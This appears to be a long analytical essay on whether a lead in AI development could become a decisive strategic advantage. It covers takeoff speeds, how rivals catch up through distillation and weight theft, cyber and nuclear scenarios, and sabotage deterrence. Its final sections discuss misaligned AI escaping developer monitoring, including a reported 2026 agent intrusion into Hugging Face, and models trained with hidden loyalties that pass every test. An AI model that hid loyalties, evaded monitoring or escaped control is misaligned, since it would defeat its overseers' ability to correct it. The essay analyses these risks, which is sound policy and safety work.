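Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be a dramatic change, since doubling takes about two decades at current growth rates. He expects a slow takeoff mainly because he thinks that before anyone builds a powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That version will already be very valuable, so investors will fund more of it and competitors will build their own. The leader's rivals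 will therefore have good AI too by the time the best AI arrives.

Christiano also doubts that a leader would want to keep its technology to itself. In his contribution to Grace's post, he argues that a small group usually sells or leases what it has invented, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. Selling is riskier in war because it may strengthen an enemy, but he still expects countries to form coalitions and share technology within them, until at most a handful of competing factions remain.

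He allows for one important exception, which is that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if a resource suddenly became far more valuable. He considers this unlikely, and less likely still if people see the change coming and bid up the price. AI chips might be such a resource if they could run AI researchers better than any human, but developers have been bidding for them for years.

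### Kokotajlo's argument from history

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument, assuming that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

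He argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year technological lead over everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs soon made those steamships obsolete too. He also imagined moving all of 1939 Germany back to 1910, and guessed that its advantage over the rest of the world combined would be about 400 chess rating points, enough to win roughly nine games out of ten. No country ever got 30 years ahead, so several great powers kept one another in check.

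If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be. Technology companies sometimes have leads that long today. Kokotajlo then had to explain how a project could keep such a lead while the rest of the world was doing more research in total than the project.

In his model, several projects discover innovations and decide whether to publish them. Every project can use all the public innovations as well as its own private ones, so the leader can stay ahead without doing more research than the rest of the world combined. If having more innovations also helps a project discover new ones faster, the leader's private stock grows faster than anyone else's.

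Spying and leaks would reduce the lead, but Kokotajlo expected them to become only slightly more common, since spies would still have to infiltrate human organisations. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. He also did not expect a project to have to sell its secrets for money. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, had operated for years without a profit.

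He described a leader whose lead shrinks from a year to six months through leaks and sales. He wrote that six months would by then be equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but with the speed-up he had assumed, it would be equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lower part of that range is well short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

The historical comparison has other problems. One critic objected that Germany in 1939 depended on imported fuel and materials that the world of 1910 might not have been able to supply in such quantities, so its tanks might have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany would conquer western Europe before that happened, then conceded that he might be wrong. The 30-year figure also comes from great powers, which already held a substantial share of the world's resources. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year accounts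 for about 0.001% of the world economy, and its spending would have to double about 17 times to equal the whole.

### The mistake about ideas and time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious error, which he says none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: by how many private ideas the leader has that its rival lacks, and by how long the rival will need to get to where the leader is now.

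Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else knows. A rival needs three years to catch up. If the field then speeds up tenfold, it produces 1,000 ideas a year and the rival needs less than four months. The leader still has its 300 private ideas, but it would need 3,000 to remain three years ahead.

Kokotajlo had argued that three years of progress at ten times the speed would equal 30 years at the old speed. That is correct, but a developer with a three-year lead starts with only three of those 30 years' worth of progress. It would have to make the other 27 years' worth itself and keep all of it private. Kokotajlo now thinks this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

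What happens to a small lead depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the lead in time stays fixed while the lead in ideas grows. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is always three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also speeds up its rivals, the lead in ideas still grows a little, but the lead in time shrinks sharply.

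He recommended leaving the original essay out of a collection of the best posts of 2019, and said its central argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion. He still thinks a decisive advantage is possible under gradual progress, and probably more likely than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaks will not speed up as much as research does. He guesses that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would be enough for a company to gain such an advantage.

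In the discussion of the review, a reader also suggested that the ability to dominate others may depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, in which case a shrinking lead in months would not matter much. Kokotajlo answered "maybe", and called his own model "a bit janky". If the reader is right, the better measure of the lead is the capability ratio, which is the leader's software quality divided by the follower's at the same date.

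### Two developers three months apart

Chan and colleagues apply the growth equation from the previous section to one developer. The following calculation, which is not theirs, applies it to two developers to show how this ratio changes. Both have the same chips and methods, share nothing, and follow the same curve three months apart. As before, λ − β is 0.39, and the leader's software takes 4.5 months to double from month 0. The capability ratio at month *t* is then about ((22 − *t*)/(19 − *t*))^2.56. The table also gives the ratio under steady exponential growth and under slowing growth, with the first doubling taking 4.5 months in both cases.

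| Month | Accelerating (λ − β = 0.39) | Steady (λ − β = 0) | Slowing (λ − β = −0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 17 | 10.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The follower is exactly three months behind in every row. If progress accelerates, the leader becomes far more capable than the follower because three months contain more and more progress. If progress slows, three months contain less of it and the follower draws closer. The second premise of the argument therefore depends on the first. A small lead in time grows into a large lead in capability only if the returns to research effort are above 1, and current estimates don't settle whether they are.

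Even in the accelerating case, most of the divergence comes near the end. The ratio takes a year to rise from 1.5 to 2.5, then climbs to about 10 over the next five months. It would fall again if progress reached a limit. Suppose both developers have to stop when their software is 512 times as good as at month 0. The leader reaches that limit a little after month 17 and the follower three months later. The leader is more than four times ahead for only about four months, so it would have to use its advantage quickly.

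A rival might also be able to match a ratio of 10 by using more chips. On the equation's simplest reading, the ratio means the leader can run ten times as many AI researchers on the same number of chips, so a rival with ten times as many chips could run just as many. But if the gains come from better researchers instead of more of them, extra chips might not make up the difference at all.

Unequal computing power matters long before the ratio reaches 10. A developer that does research twice as fast covers six months of the curve in three months. A follower with enough extra chips to work at that speed would close a three-month gap in three months and then pull ahead. If the leader has the extra chips, both its lead in time and the capability ratio grow faster than in the table.

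The calculation also ignores long training runs, which would make the ratio jump whenever either developer finished a new model. A leader that paused for three months to fix a safety problem would lose its whole lead. The calculation assumes that the two developers learn nothing from each other, which is the most favourable assumption for the leader. At the other extreme, all further progress would be public and the leader would keep only its initial advantage. The capability ratio would then stay at about 1.5, and the three-month lead would shrink to about nine days once progress was ten times as fast.

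### How followers catch up

Rivals can learn a lot without breaking any rules. They read published papers, and they hire people who know which of a competitor's experiments worked and which were a waste of time. Just knowing that something is possible also helps rivals, as Bostrom notes, because they then know what to work on.

They can also learn from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, which can be much cheaper than discovering independently how to produce such answers. This reproduces some of the other model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so it may bring a follower close to the leader's last released model, but it can't copy a better one that the leader is keeping for its own research.

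Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would close much more of the gap. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model as it is. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably penetrated them already. This is second-hand, and spies who have penetrated a company may not have copied its best model. If a follower in the accelerating example stole the leader's weights at month 17, its software would immediately become about ten times as good.

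Stolen methods lose value more quickly when research is fast. If a rival needs three months to understand and apply what it has stolen, and progress is ten times as fast as today, the methods will be behind by the equivalent of 30 months of progress at today's pace when the rival starts using them. But AI could also help the rival understand them faster, which might shorten the delay.

Some developers release their models' weights, which lets anyone with the necessary hardware start from the same point, including laboratories that could not have trained the models themselves. Falling prices also help followers, but do not necessarily bring them closer to the frontier, because they make older capabilities cheaper for everyone, including the leader. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the price of running a model at a given level of capability fell 280-fold in about two years,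 from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.07.

Followers could also combine their staff, chips and secrets. Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be hard to form, because he thought AI progress came mainly from rare, talented people talking to each other. A coalition that let its members' secrets leak would help the leader too, while one with tight enough security would effectively be another single project controlled by a few people. Christiano answered that progress depends much more on computing power, energy and data, which companies can buy from one another. In his view, a coalition could look much like the ordinary world economy.

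The same disagreement extends to whether a leader could keep its technology secret and stay ahead. Christiano argued that companies license their technology because the income pays for more research, so a project that refused to sell would soon have fewer chips than its competitors. If AI made the economy grow very quickly, investors who could support such a project one year would be poor relative to the rest of the economy the next. Another participant in the discussion suggested that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and Kokotajlo accepted the point. Leading AI developers already sell access while keeping their weights private, though competitors could use the answers to train their own models, which is called distillation.

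Finally, the leader may slow down. Wu (2022) suggests in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that the leader could run into diminishing returns while followers are still making easier gains. The slowing column of the table shows this case. Wu adds that rivals don't need to match the leader, only to acquire enough capability to resist it, which usually takes less time.

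### How a leader could stay ahead

A leader can protect its position most directly by keeping its best models for internal use. Rivals then cannot distil them, and the leader can still use them in its own research. Chan and colleagues note that developers use the relevant systems internally first, so a company could automate much of its research before outsiders knew. Withholding the models would lose the company some sales, but this would matter less if each month of faster research were worth more than the lost revenue.

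Automation could also reduce leaks. Bostrom observes that human organisations become harder to manage and keep secret as they grow, because employees have interests of their own. Copies of one AI system might not have separate interests. A project that replaced most of its researchers with AI would have fewer people whom a competitor could hire or a foreign government could bribe. It would also depend less on published research, because its own AI would do most of the work. The "wind" in Kokotajlo's analogy would then matter less, and the situation would be closer to that of the two identical cars.

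A leader could buy chips before its rivals do. Each chip can run only one developer's AI researchers at a time, and new factories take years to build, so a large purchase enlarges the buyer's AI workforce and limits everyone else's. Being known as the leader also attracts investors and talented staff. Kokotajlo adds that large companies often lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

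Governments could strengthen a leader in ways a company could not. Kokotajlo suggested in the discussion of his 2019 essay that a state might tax a fast-growing AI economy and spend the revenue on a secret project. The project would not have to sell anything, and its budget would rise as the economy grew, which answers Christiano's objection about money. Christiano agreed that a major power could gain a technological lead over others and eventually win a war easily, and that this would happen sooner if progress sped up, but he still doubted that a private company could do it.

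Followers may also find it harder to copy the leader once they are too far behind. Bostrom compares this to cycling, where a rider just behind the leader is sheltered from the wind but loses that shelter by falling too far back. Methods designed for the leader's newest systems might be useless to a developer without similar systems. A leader might also use its AI to sabotage other projects.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a leader would probably need a substantial lead to gain a decisive advantage, and that such a lead may be hard to establish. The ways of catching up listed above support that view while leading developers sell access to their best models and draw on shared research, but they are much weaker evidence about a developer that has stopped doing both.

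### Gaps between developers today

To measure a gap in time, researchers usually count the months between the best model in one group reaching a certain score and another group matching it. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate when they suggest that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

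A four-month gap is small at the current pace. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the gap corresponds to a capability ratio of about 1.9. If software progress became ten times as fast and open models still lagged by four months, the ratio would be nearly 500. Followers could therefore stay the same number of months behind and still fall much further behind in capability.

The measured lag could overstate or understate the leader's real advantage. Developers of open-weight models are not necessarily the leader's closest competitors, so the gap between the top two companies may be smaller. But the comparison covers only models that outsiders can test. If the leader has been using a better model internally for four months, its real lead could be about twice as long. A follower that has trained its model on a rival's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on original research,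 the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

Comparisons between the United States and China show a similar narrowing. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* reported that the best American model led the best Chinese model by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 but by only 1.7 per cent in February 2025, on a site where users compare anonymous answers. These figures are well over a year old, and ratings by ordinary users may miss differences on difficult tasks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* adds that the United States gained no durable lead in capability, despite having about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracting $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

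This is good evidence that leads close quickly while people do most of the research and many of their ideas spread. It is weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, when the researchers as well as the experiments would run on chips. A country with ten times as many chips could then run about ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality, and its rivals could not make up the difference by hiring people.

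## How a lead in AI could turn into dominance over other states

If the leader's software is ten times as good as its nearest rival's, the leader can get roughly ten times as much AI labour from the same chips. How much control this gives it over other states depends on what that labour can do outside the computer. AI can find flaws in a rival's software quickly, using little more than computing power. It may design a weapon just as quickly, but people or machines then have to test the weapon, produce it in large numbers and learn to use it. The argument for starting with the likely winners assumes, as its third premise, that a large lead gives control over others. This is true only if the leader can finish these slow steps before its rivals catch up or stop it.

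### Decisive and major advantages

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military superiority that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can project power widely and subdue its opponents, but a nuclear-armed opponent could still destroy its cities. A state with a "strategic monopoly" has also overcome nuclear deterrence, so what happens to its rivals depends on its decisions. As long as other states have nuclear weapons and are willing to use them, only a strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

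Causing a catastrophe takes a much smaller advantage than achieving dominance. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough technological or other superiority to put human society at risk of catastrophe. He has in mind an AI system that turns against its makers too early, fails to take over, and still kills hundreds of millions of people. Such a system might only be trying to gain some independence or protect itself from more powerful AI systems, rather than to take over.

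The term also applies to states. A state that wrecked another's economy and was then destroyed in retaliation would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. Sotala adds in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that the dangerous capabilities could appear well before superintelligence, even in fairly narrow systems. So a developer some way behind the leader could reach this lower threshold, and safety work at the leader would not prevent it unless the other developer adopted the results.

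### Cyber operations and persuasion

A leader in AI could apply its advantage to cyber operations almost at once, because attackers need computers and skilled people but no factories. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. He warned that such a model could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" and give whoever had it first a significant advantage.

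So far, cyberattacks have rarely decided anything important between states. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons. Attackers can't confidently predict the effects of their operations, they have to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they don't have enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts, which he considers the most important of the three. Predicting effects seems harder to automate, since nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's actual power grid.

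Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own systems before an attacker exploits them. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the software behind power and water systems often goes unrepaired for years or decades, because operators can't interrupt the service or the supplier has gone out of business. A leader's advantage would therefore probably appear first in attacks on infrastructure. These could do enormous damage, but the victim's nuclear forces might survive and its government might correctly identify the attacker.

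Cyber weapons are also hard to use as threats. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale distinguishes capabilities that still work after everyone knows about them, such as nuclear missiles, from those that work only while they are secret, such as cyber weapons. A state can win concessions with the first kind without using it. But if a state reveals which flaws it has found in a rival's networks, the rival can fix them, so the state has to either attack or keep the flaws secret.

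Mass persuasion is another route that needs little besides software. Whoever leads in AI could write to millions of foreign citizens individually, or concentrate on a few hundred officials. pimpale lists social engineering among routes that might be enough by themselves. But the target state can block the media and networks that carry the messages, and the people who believe them still have to win an election or take over a party or an army. Persuasion seems more useful for delaying a reaction, because a rival's leaders would have no reason to act in time if they could be kept from believing that they had fallen badly behind.

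### Weapons and the factories that make them

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead in superintelligence would bring military dominance. He expects a billion superintelligent scientists to develop much better weapons, and rapidly multiplying robot factories to build them in overwhelming numbers, including millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. Within "a matter of years", he thinks, armed forces without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed". Hendrycks and colleagues similarly think superintelligence could speed up all military innovation, and they compare its sole owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

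Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much frictions would slow progress. The frictions matter a lot if the lead is short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new weapon normally takes ten years, with four for design and six for testing, building factories and training soldiers. If AI cuts the design work to a month, the weapon still takes about six years. A rival whose AI is three months behind starts testing three months later and has the weapon three months later. By then the leader's software may have been ten times as good for a while, but its military lead is still only three months.

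The leader gains more if its AI can shorten the other six years too. Simulations might replace some of the tests, and robots might build factories faster than people. This is why Aschenbrenner's case depends heavily on robot factories. If each factory can build another in a few months, a small head start in factories grows as a head start in software does. But existing industry has to build the first robot factories, and a country with more factories, machine tools and energy might build robots faster than a country with better AI.

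Drawing on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe concluded in 2023 that states are rather unlikely to be able to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance, according to *Against racing to AGI*. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robotics has progressed slowly compared with software.

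Some military gains from AI need no new weapons. In a paper on international security, OpenAI names strategic planning and "situational awareness", the ability to understand and anticipate events, among the AI capabilities that matter most to states. A state with a lead in AI could improve both within weeks of having better models, using the forces it already had. Better planning might win a war between evenly matched armies. It would do much less for a country facing nuclear missiles, because the plan would fail if even a few of them got through.

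### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Nuclear deterrence works if a country that has been attacked can still strike back hard enough to make the attack not worth it. pimpale breaks this into three conditions. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, enough of their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must hurt the attacker. To overcome deterrence, whoever leads in AI would have to prevent at least one of these conditions from being met.

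Most proposals concern the second and third conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a "transparent ocean", in which better detection reveals where nuclear submarines are, and AI that could locate mobile missile launchers. They also mention AI-generated deception that would leave a rival unsure whether an attack had begun, and missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival launched. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner, who expects that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

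According to pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, such an attack would be decisive only if it disabled all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without unacceptable damage in return. This standard is very hard to meet. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three would survive, and the chance that none survives is only about 5 per cent. If missile defences then stop nine out of ten survivors, the chance that none gets through rises to about 74 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that none gets through, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of destroying or intercepting each warhead.

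The real targets are more varied than this. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, with long-range, short-range and experimental weapons, and China is moving quickly towards parity with the United States, according to the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026). Failures would also be correlated. One mistaken assumption about how submarines behave could leave a whole fleet intact, and the attacker couldn't discover the mistake by testing the plan on a smaller scale first. A superintelligent adviser might be confident that the plan would work, but the people employing it would have to risk their own cities to follow its advice.

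The history of missile defence is also discouraging for the attacker. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the American Strategic Defense Initiative spent heavily on intercepting missiles without making a reliable shield feasible. Better AI might succeed where that programme failed, but the attacker's rivals would see sensors and interceptors going up over several years, and could respond with more missiles, more decoys or different ways of delivering a warhead. The attacker needs everything to work at the same time, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive.

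Deterrence could nevertheless become less stable long before anybody could safely defeat it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which this might happen:

- Drones and other autonomous weapons could do serious damage without clearly crossing the line that justifies a nuclear response, until the victim threatens one anyway. They could also attack nuclear forces and command centres very quickly.
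- Better intelligence could make a disarming strike look possible. A country that merely believed its rival could find its missiles might keep them ready to launch at short notice, and treat ambiguous signals as the beginning of an attack.
- Armed forces that rely on AI for decisions could have less time to notice errors or telephone the other side. Some experiments have found that language models tend to escalate in simulated crises, though better systems might instead make decisions more carefully than people do.

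All three could end in nuclear war, a catastrophe that would give no state a decisive advantage. States might reach that point with a much smaller lead in AI than dominance would require.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also dominate without attacking anyone, if its economy grew until everyone else's was negligible. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays larger by the same proportion. But once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to make more workers, which produce more output. Davidson represents this as

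*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster and the gap widens. The table applies the equation to a leader with 60 per cent of world output that starts out growing at 30 per cent a year. These numbers are invented.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
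|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's output would become infinite a few days or weeks after the last row, so the end of the table shouldn't be taken literally. As in the software equation, most of the divergence comes late. Davidson's argument requires output eventually to double every couple of years or faster, whereas in recent history countries have doubled theirs roughly every 30 years. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

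Trade further raises the share of world output that a leader needs. If the leader has 40 per cent and the other countries trade with one another, their joint economy is larger and outgrows the leader's. One country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be a little over 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

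No country can make everything it needs, and computer chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Cutting off trade could reduce every country's output severely, perhaps to a third of its previous level. Davidson does not think this would necessarily stop a leader, because a loss that affected all countries equally would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged, and a fast-growing economy would soon recover. The leader could also separate from other countries gradually, or threaten to separate in order to get better terms from them.

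Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing obstacle. Companies in the leading country would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and manual workers are. Workers in a German factory might use an American system to learn how to build advanced robots, which could then build more robots in Germany. Foreign buyers could also take apart any physical product to see how it worked. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its existing export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power inside the leading country might make the same effort.

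In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argued that leaks would become much rarer once AI did all the research. The reader concluded that even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. The argument about leaks is plausible for software but much weaker for robots and other goods that the country sells. The conclusion also excludes attacks and strict embargoes, which are most of what other states would do if they saw this happening. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

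A country that led in AI could also claim resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have far greater resources than everyone on Earth. But this would turn a modest economic lead into dominance only if that lead were enough to take nearly all of space. Otherwise, it would secure a dominance that the country already had.

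### How large the lead would have to be

Most of these routes require more than a better model. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine numbering successive levels of AI capability. They suggest that there may be no level *N* at which AI overwhelms everyone who has only reached level *N* − 1, although people who expect a race for dominance often assume there is one. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate only rivals still at level 15.

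They do not say how much better each level is. If each level doubled software quality, software fifteen levels ahead would be about 33,000 times better. In the accelerating example of the previous section, a developer with a three-month lead would get that far ahead less than two days before the equation gives infinity. On those assumptions, a lead of a few months would never be enough in practice, because progress would reach physical limits first. If three or four doublings were enough, the same lead would be decisive for a few months, as long as the leader needed no new factories.

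The argument is weaker for technologies with a sharp threshold. A reliable method of finding submarines is worth far more than a nearly reliable one, and a small difference in AI capability might determine who gets it first. The leader would still have to put the sensors in the sea before its rival worked out the same method, and that physical work is slow.

Followers can also shorten the lead by stealing models. AI companies are generally thought to have reached the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would stop the most determined operations by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a very fast intelligence explosion might produce a lead large enough for a decisive advantage, but would also make it more likely that people lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have the advantage. They say none of these points is conclusive, but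 they think a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suppose and by no means inevitable.

### Sabotage and pre-emption

So far the rivals have mostly been trying to catch up, but a state that expects to lose its independence might instead attack the leading project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this possibility already restrains the major powers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state has two reasons to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The rival might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and have everyone else at its mercy.

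Hendrycks and colleagues describe how rival states could escalate their responses to a bid for dominance through AI. States would begin with spying, then move on to secret sabotage that makes a model train badly. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical attacks on the buildings, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Because any one rival could do this, a government planning a bid for dominance should expect to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues use this to criticise proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Satellites could easily spot the site, and many of its researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals.

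A leader would find it hard to protect itself. It could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still interfere. In the worked example, a developer goes from full automation to more than ten times today's pace of software progress in 17 months, so a leader would have to start building years earlier. Rivals would notice and might attack before it finished.

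Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, placing data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that states don't attack data centres that only serve customers. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and so kept themselves vulnerable to each other. They expect the stand-off to allow time for better verification, and don't intend it to last for decades.

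Critics doubt that MAIM describes the present situation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that it requires something close to common knowledge. Each power has to believe that superintelligence is near, that another power believes this too, that the other power will act, and that its action will either succeed or lead to total war. Superintelligence is much harder to recognise than a bomb, and governments may prefer not to notice it. They have usually held back even from attacking nuclear programmes. North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its programme, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's but did not.

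In the worked example, most of the acceleration comes in the last few months, which makes it harder for other states to recognize. Within that time, foreign intelligence services would have to notice the change, and their governments would have to agree on what it meant and accept the risk of war. They might act too late, or attack a project that was not close to superintelligence.

Mowshowitz also asks what a few months of delay would achieve, since developers keep backups and can start again. If the lead were only a few months long, the delay could prevent one state from having superintelligence alone, though it would not prevent superintelligence itself. The follower would also have to avoid being sabotaged in turn, and a leader that suspected sabotage would have strong reason to retaliate.

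The balance between attack and defence could also change. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that the leading projects would need security strong enough to keep terrorists and other small groups from stealing their models, yet weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage the projects. They rate the risk of war in such a world as high. *Against racing to AGI* adds that a leading project could use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses, and might become very resistant to hackers. Rivals would then have only missiles to stop it with, and a mistake about what was happening in one data centre could start a nuclear war.

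Sabotage also does little to slow progress outside a few large buildings. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so a project might eventually be able to use computers spread across many smaller sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect this kind of deterrence to slow AI development for a time but not stop it permanently. They are unsure whether it would raise or lower the risk of nuclear escalation compared with an open race.

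Even if a decisive advantage is impossible, governments that believe in it may behave dangerously. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, which let some countries pull away from the rest, and describes American policy as laying the groundwork for dominance. A rival that takes such statements literally has a reason to consider sabotage now. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a cause of the danger, and calls for the United States to make its AI industry better able to withstand disruption. This proposal conflicts with MAIM, which works only while every side's AI projects remain easy to sabotage.

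## Whether the AI, its owners or a government would hold the power

A decisive advantage gained by a leading project could end up with its AI systems, the people who run the company or any government with authority over it. Safety work that keeps the advantage from one of them may not keep it from the other two, and may even help them get it. So anyone trying to reduce the danger at a leading developer first has to decide whose power they are worried about.

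### An AI that escapes its developer's control

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. A misaligned system that became capable enough could use the company's lead for its own purposes, and the company's owners would then have no more say than anyone else. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute consider this the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

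Automated research could make the problem worse. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose opportunities to notice faults and the expertise to correct them. A misaligned system that helps to train its successors could pass its own goals on to them. It might also escape the computers its developer monitors, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Copies running elsewhere could be very hard to shut down.

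By then it would be too late for a board to dismiss the chief executive, so the useful work comes earlier. Alignment research tries to give AI systems the intended goals, and monitoring may catch a misbehaving system if that research fails.

### How a few people could use AI to seize power

If alignment research succeeds, the AI will do what somebody wants, so it matters who that is. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a very small group, or even one person, could take over a state, including an established democracy. The plotters might be the leaders of an AI company, or they might be a head of state, a general or a few officials with control over the company's systems.

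The simplest way to seize power with AI is to replace people with AI systems that obey one leader. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials to carry it out and run the country, and any of them can refuse. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with AI soldiers and administrators would not need the consent of human ones.

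Such a plot would also be easier to keep secret, because fewer people would need to take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot needs 50 people and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it. Its chance of staying secret is about 8 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three people, that chance rises to about 86 per cent.

The head of an AI company, or an engineer with enough access, could also train a model with a hidden loyalty, so that it passes every test and then serves that person once it is in use. Today, someone who wants to infiltrate an army has to recruit officers one at a time, and any of them might report the attempt, whereas a loyalty hidden in a model would be in every copy of it. An army could buy robots that run the model, test them, and believe it commanded them until the day of the coup. If the model also helps to build later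 models, it could hide the same loyalty in those.

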